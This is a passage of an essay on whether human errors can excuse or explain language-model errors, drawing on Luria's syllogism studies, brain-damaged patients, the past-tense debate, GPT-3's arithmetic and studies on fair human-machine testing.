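The interviews partly support this, but they also show how much the peasants could already do. Luria used some problems with familiar content, such as whether cotton, which needs heat and dry air, can grow in cold, damp England. According to Luria's figures, as given by Counihan, nine of fifteen illiterate peasants solved the familiar problems at once, and the other six did so when the interviewer asked what followed from his words. With unfamiliar content, two succeeded at once and four more after that prompt. All fifteen young people with a little schooling solved both kinds at once.

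Luria wrote that the peasants made excellent judgements about things that concerned them directly and drew all the logical conclusions. He thought that they distrusted premises from outside their own experience and didn't take them as general rules, so they heard the problem as unrelated statements. The best evidence that they heard it this way comes from another exercise, in which he asked people to repeat a problem about gold before solving it. He had said that precious metals do not rust, but one person repeated this as "Precious metals rust. Precious gold rusts." That person had lost the premise, which is a more serious difficulty than declining to accept it.

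But many of the refusals involved good reasoning. The American psychologist Sylvia Scribner told Kpelle villagers in Liberia that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, then asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man. One villager replied that someone who knew Mr Smith in person could answer, but that the villager didn't know him and so couldn't. Counihan points out that this reply is itself an argument from a general condition to a particular case. The villager reasoned about whether to answer and left Scribner's premises aside. Villagers justified their answers from the premises 22 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for Kpelle students and 82 percent for American students.

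Cole (1976), in *Foreword*, his introduction to the English edition of Luria's study, thought schooling had probably taught Luria's subjects to apply their existing modes of thought to the odd situation of an experiment, rather than given them new ones. Scribner (1976), in *Situating the experiment in cross cultural research*, reported that psychologists had largely given up the idea that they could use an experiment abroad unchanged. A villager in the 1930s may have taken a visiting official's question about bears as a request for testimony, and so been unwilling to answer about places he had never seen.

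If Cole was right, unschooled people should reason well once something persuades them to accept the premises for the sake of argument. In 1988 Maria Dias and Paul Harris tried this with children aged four to six, using premises the children knew were false, such as "all cats bark". The children reasoned better when the experimenter presented the premises as make-believe. In *Reality or Fantasy*, Dias and Harris had expected toys to help by making the premises easier to take in, but the 1988 experiments showed that pretending helped even without toys. In *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts* (2005), Dias, Roazzi and colleagues compared five-year-olds at school in England and Brazil with poor Brazilian children who had never been to school. Presenting the premises as fantasy eliminated the difference in reasoning between them.

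Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005) then tested illiterate adults in *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*. With a minimal prompt, the adults relied on their own experience, as Luria's peasants had. When asked to imagine that the premises described a distant planet, they reasoned accurately and justified their answers using what they had been told. Burnett and Medin (2008) say in *Reasoning Across Cultures* that a gap between schooled and unschooled adults still remained. They think schooling, or something that goes with it, makes people readier to reason from premises they have no reason to believe. They also point out that Luria's groups differed in much besides schooling, including work and social relations, so we can't tell from his interviews which of these differences mattered.

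Luria's peasants are therefore a poor match for GPT-3. They typically erred by refusing to guess about anything they hadn't seen, while GPT-3 would guess about anything. They were also best at reasoning about practical situations, which Marcus thinks is what language models do worst. When Luria showed a peasant called Rakmat drawings of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which three belonged together, Rakmat insisted on keeping the log, because without wood there would be nothing to build with. He missed the category "tools" but knew what the tools were for. GPT-2 tended to make the opposite mistake, as in its answer about the dry cleaning, which fit the right category but showed no grasp of the situation.

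The same person may be able to answer Luria's questions in both ways. Deglin and Kinsbourne (1996), in *Divergent Thinking Styles of the Hemispheres*, gave syllogisms to psychiatric patients after electroconvulsive therapy had temporarily suppressed one half of the brain. The patients usually reasoned strictly from the premises, even obviously false ones, when the right half was suppressed. When the left half was suppressed, the same patients relied on what they knew and refused to answer if the content was unfamiliar or false. People recovering from an induced seizure are not typical, but the finding fits Cole's view better than the idea that people who answer like Luria's peasants cannot reason any other way.

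### Abilities that patients have lost

In 1984 the neuropsychologists Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient known as J.B.R., who was recovering from brain inflammation caused by the herpes virus. He could identify about 90 percent of pictures of man-made objects but only 6 percent of pictures of living things. He could explain what a compass was, but when asked about a parrot he said only that he didn't know.

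Tiredness, inattention, confusion about the instructions or a general difficulty in finding words would have affected both kinds of question. Poor eyesight would not explain why J.B.R. also failed when he only heard the name. The remaining explanation is that he had lost much of his knowledge of living things.

One remaining explanation is that living things are simply harder. Animals look more alike than tools do, and many people see hammers more often than parrots. Brain damage might impair knowledge of the harder items first. Later researchers found that the gap shrinks in some patients when the living and man-made items are equally familiar.

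Neuropsychologists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which one patient loses one ability but keeps another, and a second patient shows the reverse. In 1991 Argye Hillis and Alfonso Caramazza reported on two patients who had named the same pictures. One was much worse at naming animals than most other things, and the other was much better at naming animals. If animals were simply harder to name, the second patient should have been worse at them too. The first patient's results likewise rule out the explanation that the other things were simply harder.

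The method shows that damage can affect two abilities separately, but not that each ability depends on a separate part of the brain. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut showed that damage to different parts of a single simulated network could cause opposite losses, one mainly of concrete words and the other mainly of abstract words. The network had no separate part for either kind of word.

Warrington and Shallice also suggested checking whether a patient fails on the same items each time. Suppose someone misses 50 of 100 pictures on Monday and 50 again on Friday. If every miss is a random lapse, only about 25 pictures should be missed on both days. If the patient has lost the knowledge of particular things, the pictures missed should be nearly the same on both days. A single test can't distinguish these two cases. Repeating it helps, but the check isn't perfect, because some words are always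 harder to recall than others.

J.B.R.'s errors about parrots, then, do count against his understanding of them, even though healthy people sometimes go blank too. They show that he had lost much of what he knew about living things, but he hadn't lost his knowledge of the world as a whole, since he could still answer well about compasses. Marcus and Davis drew a much broader conclusion from GPT-3's failures.

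### Explanations that patients invent

Some patients give wrong answers fluently and sincerely, which neurologists call confabulation. It is best known in people with severe memory disorders, but one of the clearest cases involves a man whose confabulation was not caused by memory problems.

Surgeons had treated one man's epilepsy by cutting the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. After this operation, each half sees only what appears on the opposite side of the field of view, and usually only the left half can speak. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed the man's left hemisphere a picture of a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene, then asked him to choose matching pictures from a row. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said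 that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The speaking half of his brain had never seen the snow, so it had no way of knowing why the left hand had chosen a shovel. He didn't say that he had no idea. He gave a reason, apparently believing it, and the reason was a good one. To think of it he had to know that chickens live in sheds, that the sheds get dirty and that people clean them with shovels. The error shows that he lacked access to the cause of his own action, but it does nothing to suggest that he lacked a world model. (Whether language models' false accounts of their own working are a similar case is a separate question.)

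Marinsek and Miller (2014) reviewed studies of such patients, of patients with brain damage or delusions, and of healthy people. They propose that the left hemisphere specialises in creating explanations and the right in detecting conflicts and rejecting what is implausible. If they are right, a person can lose much of the ability to check ideas but keep the ability to produce them. They would then say many absurd things while still knowing a great deal.

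Confabulation also differs from the bluffing that Alexander uses to explain AI hallucinations. The student who writes that Edison invented the cotton gin knows it is a guess and would admit it under pressure. A patient who confabulates doesn't know that the story is made up, and may defend it when questioned. Failing to correct an error when challenged is therefore not always a sign of general incomprehension, because the patient may understand the subject but be unable to notice that the answer is wrong.

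### One wrong answer, several causes

A half-asleep adult, a two-year-old and the brain-damaged patient J.B.R. might all be unable to say what a parrot is, and their answers might be identical. But the adult knows what a parrot is, the child hasn't learned yet, and J.B.R. used to know. Whether the parity argument excuses a machine depends on which of them the machine resembles. We excuse the adult because we expect a correct answer once they are fully awake, and the same excuse applies to the machine only if it could also answer correctly under better conditions.

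GPT-3 answered Marcus's questions about the keys and the dead cow correctly once Alexander and Davis had reworded them, so its earlier errors look like those of people who answer the Moses question. Its error about the dead cow's milk was different, because Davis had told it outright that the cow was dead. That error is closer to that of a student who has learned the formula but doesn't see when it applies.

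A recovery after a hint is evidence of understanding only if the hint didn't give the answer away. Children often take a repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. One of Jean Piaget's well-known tests checks whether children know that spreading out a row of counters doesn't change their number. In 1974 Susan Rose and Marion Blank found that six-year-olds did better on this test when the experimenter asked the question once instead of twice. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers will see a lot of apparent recoveries, from children and probably from language models. The remedy is to ask it after right answers too, because a child who is only being obliging will change both right and wrong answers, while one who knows the number of counters should change only the wrong ones.

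If Marcus took his children to a neurologist over such errors, the neurologist would probably first ask what else they got wrong. A child who loses track of objects when somebody moves them, but can follow equally long stories in which nothing moves, has a specific problem with tracking changes. If the child does badly on both, he or she may just be tired or may not have been listening.

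## Errors as clues to mechanism: the past tense and column addition

Marcus allows one exception in the note where he rejects human error as a standard for AI. A researcher had pointed out to him that a particular kind of error might reveal whether a program is a good model of human cognition. Marcus replied that his dissertation work with Pinker had been about exactly this, but he didn't elaborate, calling it "a story for another day".

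A child may use "went" correctly for months and then start to say "goed" now and then, although the adults around them don't. Linguists call this overregularization, because the child applies the regular pattern to an irregular verb. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko tested children on verbs they had never heard. She told them about a man who knows how to "rick" and asked what he did yesterday, and many answered that he "ricked". They couldn't have been copying anyone, so most researchers concluded that they had learned a rule, which is to add *-ed* to any verb.

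### A network with children's mistakes

In 1986 the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described a neural network that made similar errors without containing any such rule. Its 460 input units represented features of the sounds in a verb's stem, and its 460 output units represented features of the sounds in the verb's past tense. Every input unit had an adjustable connection to every output unit. After the network produced an output in training, the training procedure adjusted the connections slightly to reduce the difference between that output and the correct past tense. The network had no separate store for irregular verbs.

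Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and it learned these quite well. They then added 410 less common verbs, about four-fifths of them regular. For about the next twenty rounds of training, the network favoured regularized forms like "comed" over the irregular forms it had already learned. The correct forms then recovered. The regular verbs had all shifted the connections in the same direction, which temporarily outweighed what the network had learned about the irregular ones.

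Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a rule can describe how children speak without being stored in their heads. They borrowed a comparison with honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing against one another, not from a plan. Their argument resembles Alexander's. Researchers had taken an error as proof of a mental mechanism, and Rumelhart and McClelland produced the error without it.

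They also used a parity argument to defend the network's stranger mistakes. When they tested it on 86 unfamiliar verbs, its answers included "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured". They admitted that people were unlikely to say such things, but pointed out that children in Berko's study had given the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51 percent of the time, so children were not "perfect rule-applying machines either".

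### Errors no child makes

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), went through the same test results and counted serious failures on 20 of the 72 unfamiliar regular verbs, or 28 percent. The network produced no clear answer for six of these, including "jump" and "soak", and added the ending twice for several others, as in "typeded".

Pinker and Prince replied that, unlike children, no adult is stumped by the past tense of "soak" or says "membled" for "mailed". Adults can also recognise their own slips, and children eventually become adults. They wrote that a theory that explains only the mistakes is like a model of a car engine that does nothing, and so imitates the engine's failure to start on cold mornings.

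Pinker and Prince looked at what the wrong answers were. This is a better response to the parity argument than the one Marcus gave Alexander in 2022, because two people can both get half the questions wrong and still fail in completely different ways.

They also showed that a system of rules could produce the humanlike errors. They sketched a learner that guesses a narrow rule from each verb it hears, merges rules that make the same change, and strengthens a rule by one point for every verb that follows it. Several rules may fit the same verb, and each gets a score:

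score = strength of the rule × how well the verb fits it

In Pinker and Prince's illustration, a rule's score is its fit to the verb times its strength. The narrow rule behind "spoke" fits "speak" well and scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The regular rule fits less closely and at first scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the learner says "spoke". Once the regular rule's strength reaches 4, it scores 0.8, and the learner says "speaked". They did not offer this as a serious theory of children, but it shows that a learner with rules can produce "speaked" as well as one without them, so we can't tell from the error alone which kind of learner a child is.

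The timing of the errors was more informative. The network began to overregularize when its trainers suddenly raised the share of regular verbs from 20 to 80 percent. *Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990) recounts that Pinker and Prince checked children's vocabularies and found that about half their verbs were regular before, during and after the onset of the errors. Children's vocabulary spurt also usually comes at about 18 months, more than a year before the errors begin. The network and the children went through similar stages, but the children's errors began for a different reason.

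The same wrong word can have different causes. Children occasionally say "ated", and the network also produced it, by blending the regular and irregular patterns. But some children also say "ating", which suggests that they sometimes treat "ate" as a verb in its own right and add ordinary endings to it. Marcus and colleagues doubted that this happens often, since such errors are rare and come late. They suggested that a child may instead remember "ate" but momentarily forget that it is already in the past tense.

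### How often children say "goed"

*Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), by Marcus, Pinker and four colleagues, provided the first good figures on how often children overregularize. It analysed 11,521 irregular past tense forms from the recorded speech of 83 children and found a median error rate of only 2.5 percent. The rate stayed roughly constant from the age of two into the school years, and children used correct forms for a long period before their first error.

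The error rate helps show what causes the error. If children discarded "went" when they discovered the regular rule, they should say "goed" nearly all the time until they relearned it. A child who says "goed" once in forty times still knows "went" but occasionally fails to produce it. Most of these errors are therefore failures of performance rather than competence.

Marcus and his colleagues explained errors like "goed" with a rule and an imperfect memory. The rule adds "-ed" to a verb, while a child stores irregular forms one by one. Remembering "went" blocks the rule, but when memory fails, the rule supplies "goed". Adults can experience this with "shend", an old verb meaning "to shame". Its past tense is "shent", but anyone who hasn't heard that will probably say "shended". A young child has heard "went" many times, but fewer times than an adult has, and so is more likely to fail to remember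 it.

This explains why children make fewer errors on verbs that their parents often use in the past tense. It also explains how they recover without much help from correction, since their memory for the irregular form gets stronger. Correction often seems to have little effect at the time. In one conversation that Marcus and colleagues quote, a child says that the teacher "holded" some baby rabbits. The adult twice asks a question using "held", and the child keeps saying "holded".

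Other results counted more directly against Rumelhart and McClelland's explanation. Children did not overregularize more as regular verbs became more numerous in their vocabulary or in the speech they heard. They overregularized an irregular verb less often if it sounded like other irregular verbs, but no more often if it sounded like regular ones. Marcus and his colleagues inferred that memory for irregular verbs works rather like a network, while regular verbs depend on a rule.

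The low average rate is weaker evidence than it looks. In *More overregularizations after all* (2000), Maratsos argued that children might accept both "goed" and "went" for a while, until they had heard "went" often enough to drop "goed". The average could still be low, because children get through this period quickly with common verbs, and common verbs dominate the count.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child must hear a verb's irregular past tense 100 times before they stop using the regular form, and that they use the regular form a quarter of the time until then. If the child uses each verb as often as they hear it, they will make 25 errors on each. The errors will last two weeks for a verb that comes up 50 times a week, and nearly two years for one that comes up once a week. Over three years, the error rate will be 0.3 percent for the common verb and 16 percent for the rare one.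 The pooled rate will be only 0.6 percent, even though the child went through a period of frequent errors with both.

Maratsos found something like this in the recordings of a boy called Abe. Abe nearly always got "say" right, and that one verb counted almost twice as much in his average as all his rarely recorded verbs together, which he got wrong very often. Maratsos added that either a network or a system of rules could produce such a competition between forms. The low rate therefore does not show which mechanism is at work, and the findings about vocabulary and similar-sounding verbs are better evidence for Marcus's theory.

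McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, list three points on which the theories disagree. On Pinker's theory, children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, the ending should apply equally well to verbs of any sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to disrupt the rule separately from the memory. A network theory predicts the opposite in each case. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) did not think it was clear which theory had won.

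### Modern networks and new words

Pinker and Prince blamed many of the 1986 network's failures on the general design of such networks. Later work suggests that "membled" had a narrower cause. Rumelhart and McClelland's network represented a word as overlapping groups of three sounds, without recording the order of the groups. The words "slit" and "silt" shared none of these groups, though they contain the same sounds.

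Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, used a modern network that reads and writes a word one sound at a time. It got about 99 percent of unfamiliar regular verbs right and produced no blends like "ated". On unfamiliar irregular verbs, its only errors were overregularizations, such as "throwed". It made a few odd mistakes on regular verbs, such as "thun" for "thinned" and "traud" for "tried", but Kirov and Cotterell judged its errors humanlike overall.

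The likeness is weaker than it sounds, because the network had never been trained on "threw". Its task was like that of an adult guessing the past tense of an unfamiliar verb such as "shend", while a child may say "throwed" after using "threw" correctly for months. A closer parallel appeared during training, when the network alternated between "clinged" and "clung", as children do with some verbs.

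Kirov and Cotterell chose not to ask whether their network used rules. A network's success doesn't show that it works without them. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) uses "rule" to mean an open-ended instruction, such as adding *-ing* to the stem of any verb, which works like an equation with a variable in it. He also argues that many networks carry out such rules, sometimes without their designers intending it. The same could be true of GPT-2.

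People asked for the past tense of a made-up verb such as "scride" might choose "scrided", "scrode" or "scrid". Kirov and Cotterell compared how often people chose each form with the probability their network gave it. The correlation was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, where 1 would mean that people and the network ranked the forms identically. The correlations for an older rule-based program were lower, at 0.35 and 0.36.

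In *Are we there yet?* (2019), Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater retrained the same kind of network from 20 random starting points. Every version learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but the correlation with people on regular forms ranged from 0.15 to 0.56. The researchers then trained 50 networks, treated each as one participant and pooled their answers. The pooled answers matched people's less well than the older program's did.

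So a network's resemblance to people may partly be luck, and testing one copy can't reveal this. Two systems can also make different errors without working in fundamentally different ways. These networks had the same design and very nearly the same accuracy on real verbs, yet some behaved much more like people than others.

The past tense is a poor test for telling rules from analogy, because the regular pattern is so common that both usually produce *-ed*. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore examines how language models turn adjectives into nouns, where English is less predictable. We say "selfishness" but "availability", and an invented adjective might take either ending. The researchers fitted a rule-based model and an analogy-based model to a language model's training data, then compared their predictions with the language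 model's choices. They concluded that analogy plays a bigger role than people had thought.

If a language model forms new nouns by analogy with familiar words, that alone does not make it less humanlike or show that it doesn't understand the nouns. Analogy is a kind of pattern matching, so its use may seem to support Marcus's view of language models, but his own theory also gives similarity to familiar words a role in how children handle irregular verbs. Theories based on analogy have also successfully described how people form words in several languages.

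### The uncarried one

The same problem came up in 2020, when OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 on arithmetic. Given some solved examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and more than 80 percent of three-digit ones. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which the researchers took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling answers from a table.

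To add 47 and 38 in columns, one adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5, and carries the 1 to the tens column, where 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8. The answer is 85, but someone who forgets the carried 1 gets 75.

A program that recalled whole sums would not be especially likely to be wrong by exactly ten. The researchers also searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17. They searched for only two ways of writing a sum, so they could have missed sums written in other ways, such as a meal's calories added up in a diet plan. Still, GPT-3 probably hadn't memorised most of the answers whole.

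One reader objected that a program would also fail to carry if it had memorised only the sums of single digits and applied them to each column separately. Such a program would look up 7 + 8 and write the 5, then look up 4 + 3 and write the 7, giving 75. It would need a table of only 100 entries and would contain nothing about how one column affects the next.

We can't tell from the wrong answer alone which of these explanations is correct, but GPT-3's right answers help. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 add up to ten or more. A program that never carried would get only 55 percent of two-digit sums right, assuming it wrote out the total of the leftmost column in full. Three-digit sums have two columns that might require a carry, so it would get about 0.55 × 0.55, or 30 percent, of those right. GPT-3 did far better than that, so it can't have treated the columns as entirely separate.

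GPT-3 might still have been guessing when to carry from a usually reliable clue. Another reader therefore asked whether it ever carried a one when it shouldn't. The answer would distinguish a program that has the rule for carrying but sometimes fails to apply it from one that is guessing.

| Answer | Recalls whole sums | Carries but sometimes forgets | Never carries | Guesses when to carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
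| 47 + 38 = 85 | If it has stored the sum | Usually | Never | Sometimes |
| 47 + 38 = 75 | Rarely | Sometimes | Always | Sometimes |
| 42 + 35 = 87 | Rarely | Rarely | Never | Sometimes |

A teacher who finds 75 in a pupil's homework can check the rest of the page in the same way. Researchers can also look inside a language model for the circuits that do the addition, which they can't do with the pupil.

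### What a shared error can show

Errors can be evidence that a system has learned something. A child who says "goed" is not just repeating what adults say, and GPT-3's answer of 75 makes it unlikely that the model was reciting whole sums from memory. Alexander leaves this out of his parity argument, where he uses human errors only to excuse the machine's.

An error is much less useful for choosing between two mechanisms when both would produce it. "Speaked" is about as likely under Pinker and Prince's rules as under Rumelhart and McClelland's network, so it is little evidence for one over the other. For the same reason, a mistake that GPT-3 shares with a five-year-old does not show that the two reason alike. Alexander's counterexample to Marcus works even if they reason differently, but shared errors are not enough to support his later claim that AI systems say false things for the same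 reason people do.

Errors that only the machine makes show that it works differently from a person, but the difference may be superficial. "Membled" was good evidence that the 1986 network did not work as a child does, but poor evidence about neural networks in general, since a network that kept the sounds in order did not make such errors.

Suppose a child and a language model both say that two trophies plus one more make five. Asking about two trophies plus four, or six plus one, would show more than repeating the original question. A child who miscounts should usually be off by one or two and give larger answers for larger piles. If the model's answers hardly change with the numbers in the story, its "five" was not a miscount.

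## How to give people and machines the same test

In 2022 the data-labelling company Surge AI gave its own workers five prompts, including Marcus's about growing up in Trenton. Edwin Chen reported the results in a post called *Humans vs. Gary Marcus vs. Slate Star Codex* and declared GPT-3 the winner on every prompt. Chen wrote that 15 people answered each prompt, but the post lists 15 answers about the lawyer with the stained trousers, ten about the keys left in the pub, and five for each of the three home towns, Mykonos, Hamburg and Trenton.

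Chen counted seven workers who sent the lawyer to court in trousers and six who chose the bathing suit, though only five of the printed answers clearly have the lawyer wearing the bathing suit. Half of the ten answers about the keys put them somewhere other than the pub, including one that put them at the bottom of the ocean. Chen reports that 67 percent of people named the obvious language, but that figure combines all three towns and seems to count "Trentonish" and "east coast slang" as English. Two of the five people who answered about Trenton named English itself.

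These workers presumably knew how lawyers dress, and several were joking. One hoped the bathing suit would keep the jury's mind off the evidence, and another hoped the judge wouldn't hold the lawyer in contempt. Their answers show that the prompt is a poor test, because people who know the dress code often finish the story the way Marcus counted as a failure. The answers don't show that GPT-3 knew the dress code. A better test would have been to ask both the workers and GPT-3 whether a judge would object.

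Surge had a commercial interest in the subject. Chen says the company does a lot of work for language-model companies, and ends the post by inviting readers to run their own comparisons of people and AI on Surge's platform. Chen printed the answers, so anyone can recount them. With 15 people, though, the true share who would choose the bathing suit could be from about 20 to 64 percent.

Surge gave several people the same unfinished text that GPT-3 had received. For a fair comparison, the people and the machine should also get the same instructions and practice, answer in the same format, have the same number of tries and be marked in the same way.

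### Babies, chimpanzees and image classifiers

Psychologists who study infants and animals have dealt with this problem for decades. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that people who test machines should learn from these psychologists. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but this may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity. When they watch a puppet show instead, they look longer at an object that floats without support, as if it surprised them.

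Firestone's main examples are programs that label pictures. Some of these confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", which looks like an error no person would make. But such a program has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can describe the bars. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a few of the same labels, the people agreed with the program more often than chance. They chose "crossword puzzle" because the other labels seemed worse, not because they thought the picture was one.

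Identical conditions are not always fair, either. Experimenters reward adults with money but rats with water, because they could not study how rats learn by offering them dollars. In one study, people could recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrank below a critical size, when their accuracy fell suddenly. Image classifiers' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches. But the experimenters had picked the patches most informative to people. When other researchers picked patches that suited the classifiers, the classifiers' accuracy fell suddenly too.

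Making a test fairer can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. This is better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak.

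### The idealised human

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks critics of neural networks often compare them with an idealized version of people. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* (2021), he calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means defining a mental ability by how people exercise it and then exaggerating how well they do so. The bias has also distorted research on apes. Some researchers compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger through Plexiglas, and overlooked how much sitting on the lap might help the children.

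Buckner is also suspicious of critics who say that a machine lacks "real" or "genuine" learning. Some of them define real learning as the kind a mathematics student shows by proving a theorem from definitions. By that standard, children don't really learn to walk. A critic can also tighten such a definition whenever a machine meets it.

Another complaint is that networks need far more examples than people do. Buckner replies that an infant's ten minutes with a new toy should count as tens of thousands of examples. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in ten minutes, and the brain replays its experiences many times during sleep. His count is more useful than treating the toy as one example, but thousands of views of one toy are very alike and probably teach less than the same number of views of different toys.

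Buckner's charge covers only part of Marcus's case. Buckner cites a 2018 review by Marcus as a source of some of these criticisms, but sets aside the topics that matter most to Marcus, which are language and whether networks can tell causes from correlations. The charge fits Marcus's remark that no lawyer would consider wearing a bathing suit to court, because Surge's workers were willing to write that one did. It doesn't apply to the three trophies, because expecting adults to count to three doesn't idealise them.

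### Practice

In the sentence "The keys that the man who the dogs chase drops are rusty," the reader has to match the dogs with "chase", the man with "drops" and the keys with "are", working from the inside out. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at getting the verbs right in nested sentences like this one.

The people had received much instruction, training and feedback before the test, while the models had no such preparation. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* describes how the researcher Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompts, in place of the training. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been given.

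The examples may have taught the models the grammar instead of reminding them what the task was, but the people's training may have done the same, so this objection doesn't favour either side. Lampinen could also have made the conditions equal by testing people without training, but many of them might then have failed because they didn't know what the experimenter wanted. Marcus's prompts put GPT-3 in that position by giving it no instructions or examples, while Alexander's five-year-old at least knew that an adult was asking her a question.

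### Task demands

Some tests also require abilities they aren't meant to measure, such as remembering a list or understanding the instructions. Psychologists call these task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether task demands hurt weak models more than strong ones, as they seem to hurt younger children more than older ones.

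Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and measured each ability in two ways. On number patterns and trick questions, the models either had to write the answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. (One trick question says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is a tempting answer.) For grammar and predicting the last word of a passage, Hu and Frank either asked the model a question in words or read its probabilities directly.

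Where they scored answers as right or wrong, they measured the effect of the extra demands as

gap = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q))

where *p* is the model's accuracy on the less demanding version and *q* its accuracy on the more demanding one. With invented numbers, a small model that scores 60 percent and 20 percent has a gap of 1.8, while a large one that scores 90 percent and 80 percent has a gap of 0.8.

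The gap tended to be smaller in larger models, although the trend was not statistically significant for the trick questions and was mostly flat in the Pythia family. Hu and Frank also tested one model on number patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. The model showed both abilities earlier on the less demanding versions of the tests.

Part of this could come from guessing. A model that guesses at random will get about half of two-way choices right but will rarely write the correct answer without seeing the options, so weak models will show a large gap even if they have no hidden ability. The grammar results avoid this problem because guessing would score 50 percent on both versions, but the trend there was barely significant (p = 0.046).

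If Hu and Frank are right, later models may have done better than GPT-2 on Marcus's questions partly because they were better at taking tests. The older models would then have had more knowledge of trophies and keys than their answers showed, and the later ones would have added less to it than their higher scores indicate.

### Is this sentence grammatical?

The best-documented dispute about fair testing began when Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three models, two versions of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, whether 80 sentences were grammatically correct, as half of them were. Each model judged each sentence ten times, and they were right 59, 56 and 57 percent of the time, respectively. All three said yes too often. The second version of GPT-3 said yes 89 percent of the time. Given its accuracy, this means it accepted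 about 95 percent of the grammatical sentences and 84 percent of the ungrammatical ones. Eighty native speakers did much better on the ungrammatical sentences and changed their answers less often.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether it knows the grammar. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant feature, such as "Every child has studied" with "Every child have studied", and checked which one the model gave a higher probability. The two versions of GPT-3 got nearly every pair right, except for nested sentences, on which the people in the original study had scored only 47 percent.

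*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy, had already suggested that such probabilities correspond to a model's competence, while its answers to prompts correspond to its performance. But researchers can't read these probabilities directly from people. *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), by Leivada, Günther and Dentella, objected that the critics held people and models to different standards. People had judged one sentence at a time, whereas the models only had to prefer one of two.

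The pairs are a good test of whether a network has learned a grammatical distinction. They don't show that it can tell a user that a sentence is wrong, which is closer to what the original study measured. The most useful evidence on that is a simpler rerun in the same reply. In the original study, people chose between two keys, for correct and incorrect, while the models answered freely. Hu and colleagues gave the models the instructions that people had seen. The excess of yes answers disappeared in all but the older version of GPT-3, so the format had caused some of it. Both versions of GPT-3 still scored near chance, so the finding that they judged sentences badly held. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, did better than the people, though the sentences had been online for some time and the models may have been trained on them.

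Marking was a problem too. Dentella and colleagues counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43 percent of people accepted sentences of that type. A model that accepts them is wrong by a linguist's rule but gives the same answer as a large minority of English speakers. Goldberg, Rakshit and Hu found that GPT-4o's judgements can match those of either experts or ordinary people, depending on how the prompt frames the question. Researchers therefore have to decide which group they want the model to match and specify it in the prompt.

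The human scores also came from a selected group, because Dentella and colleagues excluded 14 people who had failed attention checks. Excluding them makes sense for finding out what English speakers know, but it would be wrong for testing Alexander's claim that inattentive adults make the same mistakes as GPT-3, since it removes those adults.

Repeating a question also tests people and models differently. People saw each sentence ten times in a session that typically lasted about nine minutes, so they could remember their earlier answers. A model that receives each question afresh has no earlier answers to remember. If it answers at random, with a 70 percent chance of "yes" and otherwise "no", two answers in a row will differ 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Such a model is unsure, but its changing answers don't show that it is answering without any method.

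### One right answer in ten

Gwern, a writer who experimented extensively with GPT-3 in 2020, proposed a rule for interpreting these tests: sampling a model's output can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. "The question is not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works," Gwern wrote. Gwern compared GPT-3 to a child taking an IQ test. A frightened or bored child can easily get a low score but is unlikely to get a very high one by accident.

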